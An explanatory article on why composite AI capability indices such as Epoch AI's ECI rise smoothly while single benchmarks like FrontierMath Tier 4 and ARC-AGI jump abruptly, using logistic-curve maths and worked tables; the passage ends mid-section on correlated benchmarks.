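# Smooth composite capability indices and abrupt progress on single AI benchmarks

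## What are a benchmark curve and a composite index?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, with a scoring rule. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. People use both to track how fast AI is improving. A benchmark curve plots the best score on a single benchmark over time. It often stays near zero, climbs steeply over a few months and then flattens near the top, whereas the best score on a composite index rises in a nearly straight line.

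### Floor, ceiling and saturation

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering history, law, genetics and many other subjects. GPT-2 got 32.4%. GPT-3, the best model when the test came out in 2020, got 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies largely stopped reporting their scores.

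Each MMLU question has four options, so the test's floor, the score expected from random guessing, is about 25%. GPT-2 scored barely above that. On a test with open answers, the floor is normally zero. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers honestly cannot score much above 93%, which makes that the practical ceiling. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences within it could be noise. MMLU is therefore saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer tells them apart.

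A benchmark's floor hides differences between models just as its ceiling does, although people notice it less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. A series of zeros is therefore compatible with either no progress or a great deal of it. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Scores are informative only while models are between the floor and the ceiling, and models now improve fast enough that this period can be short.

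### The logistic curve

Ho and colleagues put this shape into a formula, and they start from about the simplest assumption available. A model's score goes up in proportion to its capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard for it (0%) or far too easy (100%). In practice the corners are rounded, so they use the logistic curve, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). It runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. The expected score is then

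score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty. The curve converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score, and statisticians call such a curve a link function.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08 on the institute's scale. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Putting those two slopes into the formula gives these expected scores:

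| Capability minus difficulty | Slope 0.08 | Slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 17% | 1% |
| −10 | 31% | 11% |
| −5 | 40% | 26% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +5 | 60% | 74% |
| +10 | 69% | 89% |
| +20 | 83% | 99% |

A model has to gain 2.77/α points of capability to go from 20% to 80%, or about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where one more point of capability adds α/4 to the expected score, or 2 percentage points on WeirdML and a little over 5 on ARC-AGI. Twenty points below the midpoint, one more point adds only about 0.3 percentage points on ARC-AGI, which few people would distinguish from noise.

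What makes a slope steep is largely the makeup of the test. Ho and colleagues interpret α as reflecting how widely the tasks within a benchmark differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can manage one can manage most of them, and the score shoots up. A test that runs from trivial to nearly impossible gives a long, gentle rise. (Where guessing earns 25%, the S starts from 25%, and "difficulty" then means the capability at the curve's midpoint, 62.5%, if the ceiling is 100%.)

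The formula relates a benchmark score to capability and does not include time. If capability grows at a steady pace, a plot of scores against time will have the same S shape. But a score could also rise sharply because capability itself did, and the two cases can look alike on a chart of one benchmark.

### Three ways to build a composite

The simplest composite index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. Individual tests are weighted from 5% for AutomationBench-AA, which covers routine work in business software, to 15% for a test such as FrontierCode 2.0, which involves changing open-source software. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral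 Large 4, which scores 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general questions. Its total of 26.0 is the average of those four scores, allowing for rounding.

Eight of the nine tests produce percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, from comparisons between models' work. To convert this rating to a percentage, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25%.

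Because the index is a weighted average, a gain on one test raises it in proportion to that test's weight. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, has a weight of 10%, so a gain of ten percentage points on it adds one point to the index, whether the model went from 5% to 15% or from 85% to 95%. The index is capped because the test scores are capped, so the firm has to retire tests as models master them, as it did with three in version 4.0. A score of 40 under one version therefore does not mean the same as a 40 under the next.

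Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from model scores on 41 benchmarks, though many models have no score on some of them. It fits the logistic equation to the available scores by finding the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) that together best reproduce them. None of these quantities can be observed directly. A model's ECI is its fitted C, so it measures a latent capability, one inferred from the pattern of scores.

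The fit depends on models tested on more than one benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for a mathematics competition, so OTIS Mock AIME must be far harder. GPT-5 scores 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder still. These overlapping results put GSM8K and FrontierMath on one scale, even if no model was tested on both.

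That scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. GPT-4 then scores about 126. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

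Only the differences between models' scores on the index are meaningful. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, whether from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. On a given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of the expected score (the share solved divided by the share missed) by the same factor, e^α, which is about 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Whether these steps are equal in any other sense depends on the link function, which Epoch AI assumes rather than measures.

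Unlike an average of benchmark scores, the ECI has no maximum. New and harder benchmarks can be added without starting the index over, though existing values may shift a little. Benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models lose most of their influence on those models' ECIs. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, computing power or information about who built the model.

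The third kind of composite has a more tangible unit, human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them more than a hundred software tasks and, for most of these, pays skilled people to do the same task and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's chance of success as tasks get longer for humans, then find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the model's time horizon, which is about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them, which is usually much less. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. At success rate p, the horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β expresses how sharply success falls off with length (METR, 2026). If β is 1, the 80% horizon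 is a quarter of the 50% one. METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time, while the ECI infers difficulty from the models' own scores. The two can disagree, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that for AI the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This scale can also reach its limit. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

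Although they are built differently, the fitted scale and the time scale move together fairly closely. Ho and colleagues found that their fitted capabilities alone explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

### The argument and its two readings

The usual explanation of why composites look so calm while single benchmarks look so jumpy has three steps:

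1. The score on a single benchmark rises steeply, because only a limited band of capability lies between its floor and its ceiling.
2. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so they rise at different times.
3. At any moment some benchmarks are rising while others have finished or have yet to start, so the combination rises smoothly.

The three mathematics tests track progress one after another in this way. When GPT-4 appeared, scores were near the maximum on GSM8K and near zero on the competition exam. By the time of GPT-5, scores on the competition exam were also near the maximum, and scores on FrontierMath were a quarter of the maximum.

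Strictly, the third step describes an average, whereas the ECI inverts the S-curves to estimate each model's capability. The result is smooth if the fitted capabilities of successive leading models happen to lie near a line. Ho and colleagues found that they do. Across 179 models and 38 benchmarks, capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. "Smooth" here means free of sudden steps. The pace can still change, and their data fit a near-doubling of it from spring 2024.

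There are two ways to interpret this. The first is that the smooth line tracks real capability. On this view, models improved steadily, and their scores on single benchmarks jumped because each test covers only a narrow range of capability, which models pass through quickly. The best evidence for this interpretation is probably that the fit doesn't use dates. Nothing in the equation requires a 2025 model to be a fixed distance above a 2024 one, yet the results fall close to a straight line over time.

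On the second reading, the smoothness is a product of averaging, and it hides jumps. Enough steep rises, spread out in time, will add up to a gentle slope, even if each one reflects a skill that models really did acquire all at once. If a model went overnight from zero to full marks on AutomationBench-AA, the Intelligence Index would rise by five points, which could be mistaken for an ordinary good release. Averaging dilutes a single-skill jump, a sudden gain confined to one skill or benchmark, much more than a common jump, which raises scores on many benchmarks at once.

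Supporters of the second reading can also point out that a single number ordinarily leaves out a lot. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On versions of the index restricted to one field, Astra scores 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra therefore leads overall but trails in software engineering. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity.

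The two readings can both be partly right, since capability could grow steadily in most respects and jump in a few. They differ on what happens while capability is still too low for the benchmark to measure. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 80% in half a year. If the first reading is right, a finer measurement would have shown models getting closer to solving those tasks long before the score rose. Under the second, there may have been no such progress to detect.

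## How abruptly do single benchmarks rise, and how far does the composite move meanwhile?

A rise from 2% to 80% in half a year would be fast but not unprecedented. How long a rise takes depends on the benchmark's slope and on how fast capability is growing when models reach it.

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend line for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by only 6 points a year. ARC-AGI scores go from 20% to 80% over a 13-point rise in the ECI, which takes about 11 months at 14 points a year. The corresponding 35-point rise for WeirdML takes two and a half years.

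ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4 in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so WeirdML's slower rise starts earlier and ends later. On Epoch AI's trend lines, a typical leading model would have passed 20% on ARC-AGI in October 2024 and 80% in September 2025. On WeirdML, it would have passed 20% around the start of 2024 and 80% in the summer of 2026.

At the older pace of 6 points a year, the same rises would take a little over two years and nearly six years, respectively. So progress on single benchmarks looks more abrupt now than it did in 2023, even when the way they are built hasn't changed.

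### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* scores come from the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and it solved two problems, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. Claude Fable 5 came out 28 weeks later, on 9 June 2026, and solved 36 problems, or 88%, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

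Both scores are on version 2 of the test, which Epoch AI released three days after Fable 5. It had corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, and scores rose across the board. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the old set in the run that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes, but 20% of the new one. Comparing an older score from version 1 with a newer one from version 2 therefore makes the rise look steeper than it was. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records a tenfold increase in the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write during a problem) in November 2025, after models had increasingly run over the limit.

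A model's ECI can shift by a point or two between fits, so the table lists Tier 4 scores beside ECI values from a single fit to data from 1 September 2026. In that fit, Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 150.0 and Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5. The approximate Tier 4 score for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the rest come from Epoch AI's pages on each model, such as *GPT-5* and *Claude Opus 4.6*.

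| Model | Release | Tier 4 (v2) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 22% | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 20% | 150.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5% | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 75% | 158.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 162.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 83% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 73% | 161.6 |

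Three models in the table have an ECI of about 150, but Opus 4.5 solved only two problems while the other two models solved eight or nine. Opus 4.5 was weak at this kind of mathematics for its general level. It was also about 4 points below Epoch AI's trend line on the day it came out, whereas Fable 5 was on the line. The rise from 5% to 88% is therefore partly due to one company catching up with the field.

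The record across all companies rose more gradually. It stood at 22% or more from August 2025, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models reached 46% that December, and GPT-5.5 reached about 75% in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in September 2026. The rise from 22% to 88% was still steep, taking ten months. The ECI record rose by 12.5 points in that time, which is substantial general progress, about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

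### Faster and slower rises

Some scores rose faster. On OTIS Mock AIME, the practice competition paper, the best score in Epoch AI's data was 7% in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini got 47% in September and o1 got 73% in December. The ECI record went from 130 to about 141 over those six months, so the composite also rose unusually fast.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI, rose much as they did on Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro scored 18% in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* page, and Fable 5 reached 89% in June 2026, while ECI rose 12 points.

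ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported November scores on the standard setup of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and a companion review of Astra. Between March and November, the highest score on the composite Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 159 to 174.

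How abrupt this rise looks depends on the setup. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when OpenAI ran it with its own harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and changed two settings to match real use more closely. By that measure, the benchmark was saturated within six months of its launch. On the standard setup, the top score was still a fifth short of the maximum in November.

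The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, has risen more slowly. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is a sixteenfold gain, but the ECI rose about 23 points over the same period, and the score is still below 50%.

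Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, makes the most useful contrast with Tier 4 because scores on the two started at nearly the same level, with GPT-5 getting 25% on the exam and 22% on Tier 4. Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 but only 53% on the exam when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it, though 9% of the exam questions went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may have lowered the score. Models do better with tools, and OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65% with them, but those scores belong to a separate series.

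The logistic formula allows a rough comparison of all these rises. It implies that the slope is the change in log-odds divided by the capability gained:

α ≈ [ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))] / (C₂ − C₁)

GPT-5 solved 9 of the 41 problems on Tier 4, and Fable 5 solved 36. The log-odds of solving a problem rose by 3.24 over 12.5 ECI points, a slope of 0.26, which is a little steeper than ARC-AGI's. Dividing 2.77 by the slope gives the distance in ECI points between scores of 20% and 80%.

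| Benchmark | Scores compared | ECI points gained | Points from 20% to 80% | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% to 79% | 15 | 7 or fewer | 6 months or less |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 7% to 73% | 11 | 8 | 7 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 18% to 89% | 12 | 9 | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 22% to 88% | 12.5 | 11 | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI | Epoch AI's fit | – | 13 | 11 months |
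| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41% | 23 | 19 | 16 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25% to 53% | 12.5 | 28 | 2 years |
| WeirdML | Epoch AI's fit | – | 35 | 2½ years |

Except for the two fitted slopes, each row is estimated from only two scores, and some rows use ECI values from different fits, so a row could easily be off by a third. The order at the extremes is probably right. The benchmarks that rise most slowly also seem to have the most varied content, which fits Ho and colleagues' interpretation of the slope, but eight benchmarks are too few to establish that.

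### One release across many tests

A comparison across a year includes a lot of ordinary progress on both sides. The eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, are a narrower window. In Epoch AI's September *Models* ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol has an ECI of 162 and GPT-6 Astra has 166. On version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the score barely rose, from 60.9 to 61.2.

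OpenAI's launch table gives both models' scores on 31 capability tests, if variants of the same test are counted separately and composites are left out. ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 99.9%, though part of that gain may come from the changed harness. Accuracy in transcribing string quartet scores rose from 19% to 84%, and Terminal-Bench Science from 22% to 65%. Another seven tests rose by between 20 and 34 percentage points. But 16 of the 31 rose by less than ten points. LifeSciBench went from 59.9% to 60.3%, and DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, from 72.7% to 74.1%.

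Some of the small gains were on tests with little room left to improve, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where the score was already 94.6%. Others were on tests with plenty of room, such as LifeSciBench. OpenAI also chose which test results to publish at its launch, and a company has more reason to include a large gain than a small one, so scores on the typical test probably rose less than this table suggests.

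### Are the curves S-shaped at all?

So far the logistic curve has been an assumption. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested it on five benchmarks before asking whether AI has a general factor. For each benchmark, he fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) and a straight line to the highest score to date at each point between 2020 and 2025. He compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. AIC falls as the fit improves and rises by two points for every parameter, so an S-curve with four parameters has a penalty four points larger than a line with two.

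The straight line was the best model for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K it beat the logistic curve by 0.8, which is less than the logistic curve's penalty for extra complexity, so the logistic curve was closer to the data. On MATH the line won by 7.5 and was also closer to the data. On GPQA Diamond the logistic curve beat the line by almost 13. For MMLU and for HumanEval, a programming test, an S-curve beat the line by 2.3 or less, which is weak evidence, and the winning curve for HumanEval levels off at an impossible 104%.

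Krakauer had only seven to ten data points per benchmark and calls conclusions from such a small sample provisional. The data for a benchmark also begin with the first published score. If nobody ran the early models that would have scored near zero, the flat start is missing and the rest can look straight. Still, the GSM8K result agrees with Epoch AI's data, in which scores on that test rise gently. LLaMA-13B scored 21% with an ECI of about 101, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 82% with an ECI of 122. At 6 ECI points a year, that 21-point climb would take three and a half years, and a few records spread over that time could easily resemble a line.

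### How many benchmarks have flattened out

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of benchmark saturation. It examined 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which appear in at least five developers' reports, and found that 29 were saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, while those put together by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did so.

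Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise to be expected in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference. S is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and falls towards 0 as they spread out. To stop the largest tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as though a test with n questions had only √n. If the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88% on a 400-question test, S is 0.96 (very high saturation, in their classification) when SE is based on 20 questions, but 0.44 (moderate) when it is based on all 400. When they switched from √n to n on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same class. The count of 29 is therefore much less firm than the finding about age.

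The index can also be high when the leading models are bunched together at a low score, before a rise has begun. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to tell from saturation. The study is a snapshot, so it gives no rise times. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that benchmarks saturate within one to three years, which is roughly consistent with the table of rise times.

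Abrupt rises are common, but some benchmarks rise much more slowly. At the 2026 pace, a test whose tasks are all about equally hard can go from 20% to 80% in six to eleven months, while a broad test takes two years or more. The fast rises get most of the attention because a gain of four points a quarter doesn't make news. The composite also moved during the steep year-to-year rises, with the ECI gaining at least 11 points in each. The only exception was the eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra, when a few scores rose sharply while the composites moved by 4 points or less.

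## Why does averaging many steep curves give a smooth line?

An average of benchmark scores can rise in a nearly straight line even when each score rises abruptly. Whether it does depends mostly on how evenly the benchmarks' difficulties are spread, and surprisingly little on the number of benchmarks.

Take a composite that gives N benchmarks equal weight. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose that each benchmark follows the logistic curve with the same slope α, so that they differ only in difficulty. If D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, the composite at capability C is

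A(C) = (1/N) Σ σ(α(C − D_b))

where Σ means adding up over all the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is an average of this kind, except that its weights are unequal. The ECI is not an average, and may be smooth for reasons of its own.

Exam designers use the same sum in item response theory, which relates test answers to ability. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that a person's expected total score is the sum of their chances of getting each question right. A benchmark score is likewise an average over tasks, so it rises gradually with ability when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

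### The growth rate of the average

When capability rises by one point, a benchmark with expected score p gains about αp(1 − p). The composite's growth rate is the average of these gains:

A′(C) = (α/N) Σ p_b(1 − p_b)

Each benchmark's contribution to the growth rate, plotted against capability, is a bump centred on the benchmark's difficulty. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the score gains 5.25 percentage points per ECI point at the peak of the bump, half as much 8.4 points to either side, and almost nothing 20 points away. The growth rate is therefore roughly a count of the benchmarks with difficulties within about ten points of capability C, with the nearest counting most.

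Plotted against ECI, the rate at which a benchmark's score rises forms a bump, which is tall and narrow for a steep benchmark and low and wide for a gentle one. The area under the bump is the same for both, because every score eventually rises from 0 to 100%. If benchmarks are spaced s ECI points apart, the sum of their scores therefore rises by an average of 100/s percentage points per ECI point, whatever their slopes.

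If the benchmarks' difficulties are evenly spread, the number of benchmarks rising steeply at once stays constant, and the composite is a straight line. If the difficulties are bunched together, that number is low, then high, then low again, and the composite is an S-curve. A gap in the difficulties produces a plateau in the composite.

The growth rate also depends on how far apart the current scores are. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed team of how AI agents improve while they work on long tasks, uses an identity that carries over directly to benchmarks:

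A′(C) = α[A(1 − A) − V]

V is the variance of the scores across benchmarks. Suppose that the composite score is 50%. If every benchmark is at 50%, V is zero and the composite rises by 5.25 points per ECI point. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it rises by 3.5 points. If half the benchmarks are at 100% and the other half are at zero, it does not rise.

*EdgeBench* also proves that many jagged task curves average out to a single S-curve if their midpoints and speeds are close enough together. Averaging removes the jaggedness but does not make the tasks' difficulties more similar. For the average to be a straight line, the midpoints must instead be well spread out.

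### How close together the difficulties must be

Picture a long ladder of benchmarks, each s points harder than the last. The composite grows fastest as models pass the difficulty of a benchmark and slowest halfway between two. Any repeating pattern like this can be broken down into its average and a series of waves. The height of the largest wave, as a share of the average growth rate, is

ripple ≈ 2x / sinh x, where x = 2π²/(αs)

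The function sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 grows exponentially, so the ripple shrinks very fast as the benchmarks get closer together in difficulty. With a slope of 0.21 and difficulties 13 points apart, x is 7.23 and sinh x is about 690, so the growth rate varies by only 2% either side of its average. Doubling the spacing to 26 points reduces x to 3.62 and sinh x to about 18.6, which raises the ripple to 39%.

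Adding up the bumps directly gives nearly the same answer, and it also works for wide spacings, where the smaller waves start to matter:

| Points between difficulties | Slowest growth (average = 100%) | Fastest growth (average = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | 98% | 102% |
| 20 | 83% | 117% |
| 26 | 63% | 141% |
| 39 | 26% | 205% |

Thirteen points is also the distance over which a benchmark with this slope goes from 20% to 80%. Since x depends only on the product of slope and spacing, the same rule of thumb works for any slope. The composite rises almost perfectly steadily if each benchmark reaches 20% about when the previous one reaches 80%. Tests as gentle as WeirdML could be 35 points apart, but tests as steep as ARC-AGI-3 could be no more than about 7.

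Even a 39% ripple in the growth rate would be hard to see on a chart. The slow and fast stretches keep cancelling out, so with ten benchmarks 26 points apart, the composite stays within about 0.6 percentage points of a straight line. Ordinary noise in the scores could easily hide a deviation that small.

A smooth line doesn't require many benchmarks. Four of them, spaced 13 points apart, would cover the range from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2, and one more beyond each end would keep the line from flattening there. Together, these six could trace more than three and a half years of progress as a nearly straight line if the horizontal axis showed capability. If it showed time, the line would bend upwards in late 2024, when the ECI began to rise faster, because averaging doesn't hide a change in the general pace.

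Real benchmarks are less evenly spaced in difficulty. If their difficulties were random, the growth rate would typically differ from its average by a fraction √(αs/6), where s is now the average spacing. At an average spacing of 13 points, that fraction is two thirds, compared with 2% for evenly spaced benchmarks. At 2 points, roughly the average spacing if Epoch AI's 41 benchmarks were scattered over 80 points, it is still about a quarter. Adding more benchmarks can therefore make up for irregular spacing, but only slowly. People tend to write harder tests once models master the old ones, which probably spaces the difficulties more evenly than chance would.

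### Bunches and gaps

How closely the difficulties must cluster for the composite to look abrupt depends on the slope of the benchmarks' curves. The bump for a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 has a standard deviation of 8.6 points. When difficulties vary, their variance adds to the bump's. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 5 points, the composite's bump has a standard deviation of √(8.6² + 5²), or about 10 points. The composite then rises only about 16% more slowly than a single benchmark, however many benchmarks it contains. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 20 points, the composite's bump has a standard deviation of about 22 points, and the spread of difficulties determines nearly all of the composite's shape.

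The composite's curve is the average of the benchmarks' curves, and it rises more gradually than a single logistic curve drawn at their average difficulty. For four benchmarks 13 points apart, the composite takes 32 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%, whereas the single curve takes 13. Medical statisticians face the same problem. *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models* (Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre, 2026) analyses data from 46 people starting HIV treatment. The amount of virus in their blood fell fast and then levelled off, but the time before it levelled off ranged from a week to two and a half months. The group average therefore bends more gradually than a typical patient's curve. The paper notes that this happens even if each patient's rate of decline changes abruptly.

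Removing one benchmark from the 13-point ladder leaves a gap, and halfway across it the composite grows at a third of its usual pace. Removing three neighbouring benchmarks cuts growth at the midpoint to 2.5% of the usual pace. In that case, at 14 ECI points a year, the composite would spend nearly three years growing at less than half its normal rate, even though the models kept improving at the same rate as before.

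A composite can flatten because capability has stopped improving or because nobody has written the next test, and the curve alone doesn't distinguish the two. The airspeed record is an example of a real halt. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on forecasting, describes it as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits. Better technology replaced the earlier generations, but nobody paid for a successor to the last one, so the record still stands at about 3,500 km/h.

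### When one benchmark jumps and when they all do

So far we have assumed that capability rises steadily. If a capability instead jumps, the effect on the composite depends on how many benchmarks the jump affects.

Suppose 50 equally weighted benchmarks each have a slope of 0.21, and their difficulties are spaced 2 points apart, covering about 100 points of the ECI scale. Over most of that range, their average score rises one percentage point per ECI point. At the recent pace of ECI growth, the average would rise 14 percentage points a year.

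If one of the 50 benchmarks jumps from 0 to 100% overnight while the others stay the same, the average rises by 100/50 = 2 points. This is the most a single benchmark can add, and ordinary progress adds as much in about seven weeks.

Now let capability itself jump by 10 ECI points overnight. This common jump lifts every benchmark near that level, and the ones in the middle of the jump gain most:

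| Difficulty, relative to the middle of the jump | Score before | Score after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 96% | 99% | 4 |
| −10 | 74% | 96% | 22 |
| 0 | 26% | 74% | 48 |
| +10 | 4% | 26% | 22 |
| +20 | 1% | 4% | 4 |

Each benchmark gains less than half as much as the first one did, but so many gain at once that the average rises by 10 points, or eight and a half months of ordinary progress. With 500 benchmarks over the same range, the single-skill jump would add only 0.2 points to the average, while the common jump would still add 10.

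Many jumps fall between these extremes. If five programming tests among the 50 depend on one skill that models suddenly acquire, all five could go from 0 to 100% and raise the average by 10 points, as much as the common jump did. One would have to look at the separate scores to find out which had happened.

When tests overlap, the skill they share can also get more weight in the average than any single test has. Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that two of the six tests averaged in the Open LLM Leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. A gain in whatever they share therefore affects two of the six scores, which together make up a third of the average, although each test nominally has a weight of one sixth. Ho and colleagues point out a similar problem with the fitted approach, where arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar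 difficulty would in effect double its weight.

If every benchmark jumps from floor to ceiling, but at a different time, their average can still rise smoothly. Psychologists have seen the same effect in studies of learning. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each went suddenly from guessing to getting nearly everything right, at widely varying times. The average curve rose gradually across the whole session and matched no individual learner. When they aligned the learners by the moment of insight, the average curve showed the sudden jump.

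If fifty benchmarks each jumped from 0 to 100% at different times, their average would rise in steps of 2 points. With jumps at regular intervals and the usual noise in each test, the average would look like a smooth line, even if no underlying capability rose steadily.

Lining benchmarks up by the date at which each first passes some score would show how steep the individual rises are, but it can also make noise look like a leap. The first score above a threshold is more likely to be high by luck, and the scores just before it are low partly because they had to fall below the threshold. Smith and Ell checked for this effect with a further simulation and found that it accounted for almost none of the leap of about 40 percentage points that people made in two real experiments. The distortion could be larger with only a few scores per benchmark.

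### How many independent benchmarks there are

Benchmarks seldom jump entirely alone or all together, so a composite usually smooths less than the number of its benchmarks suggests. If a benchmark's sudden gains and losses around its trend have variance v, the average of N independent benchmarks has variance v/N. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger:

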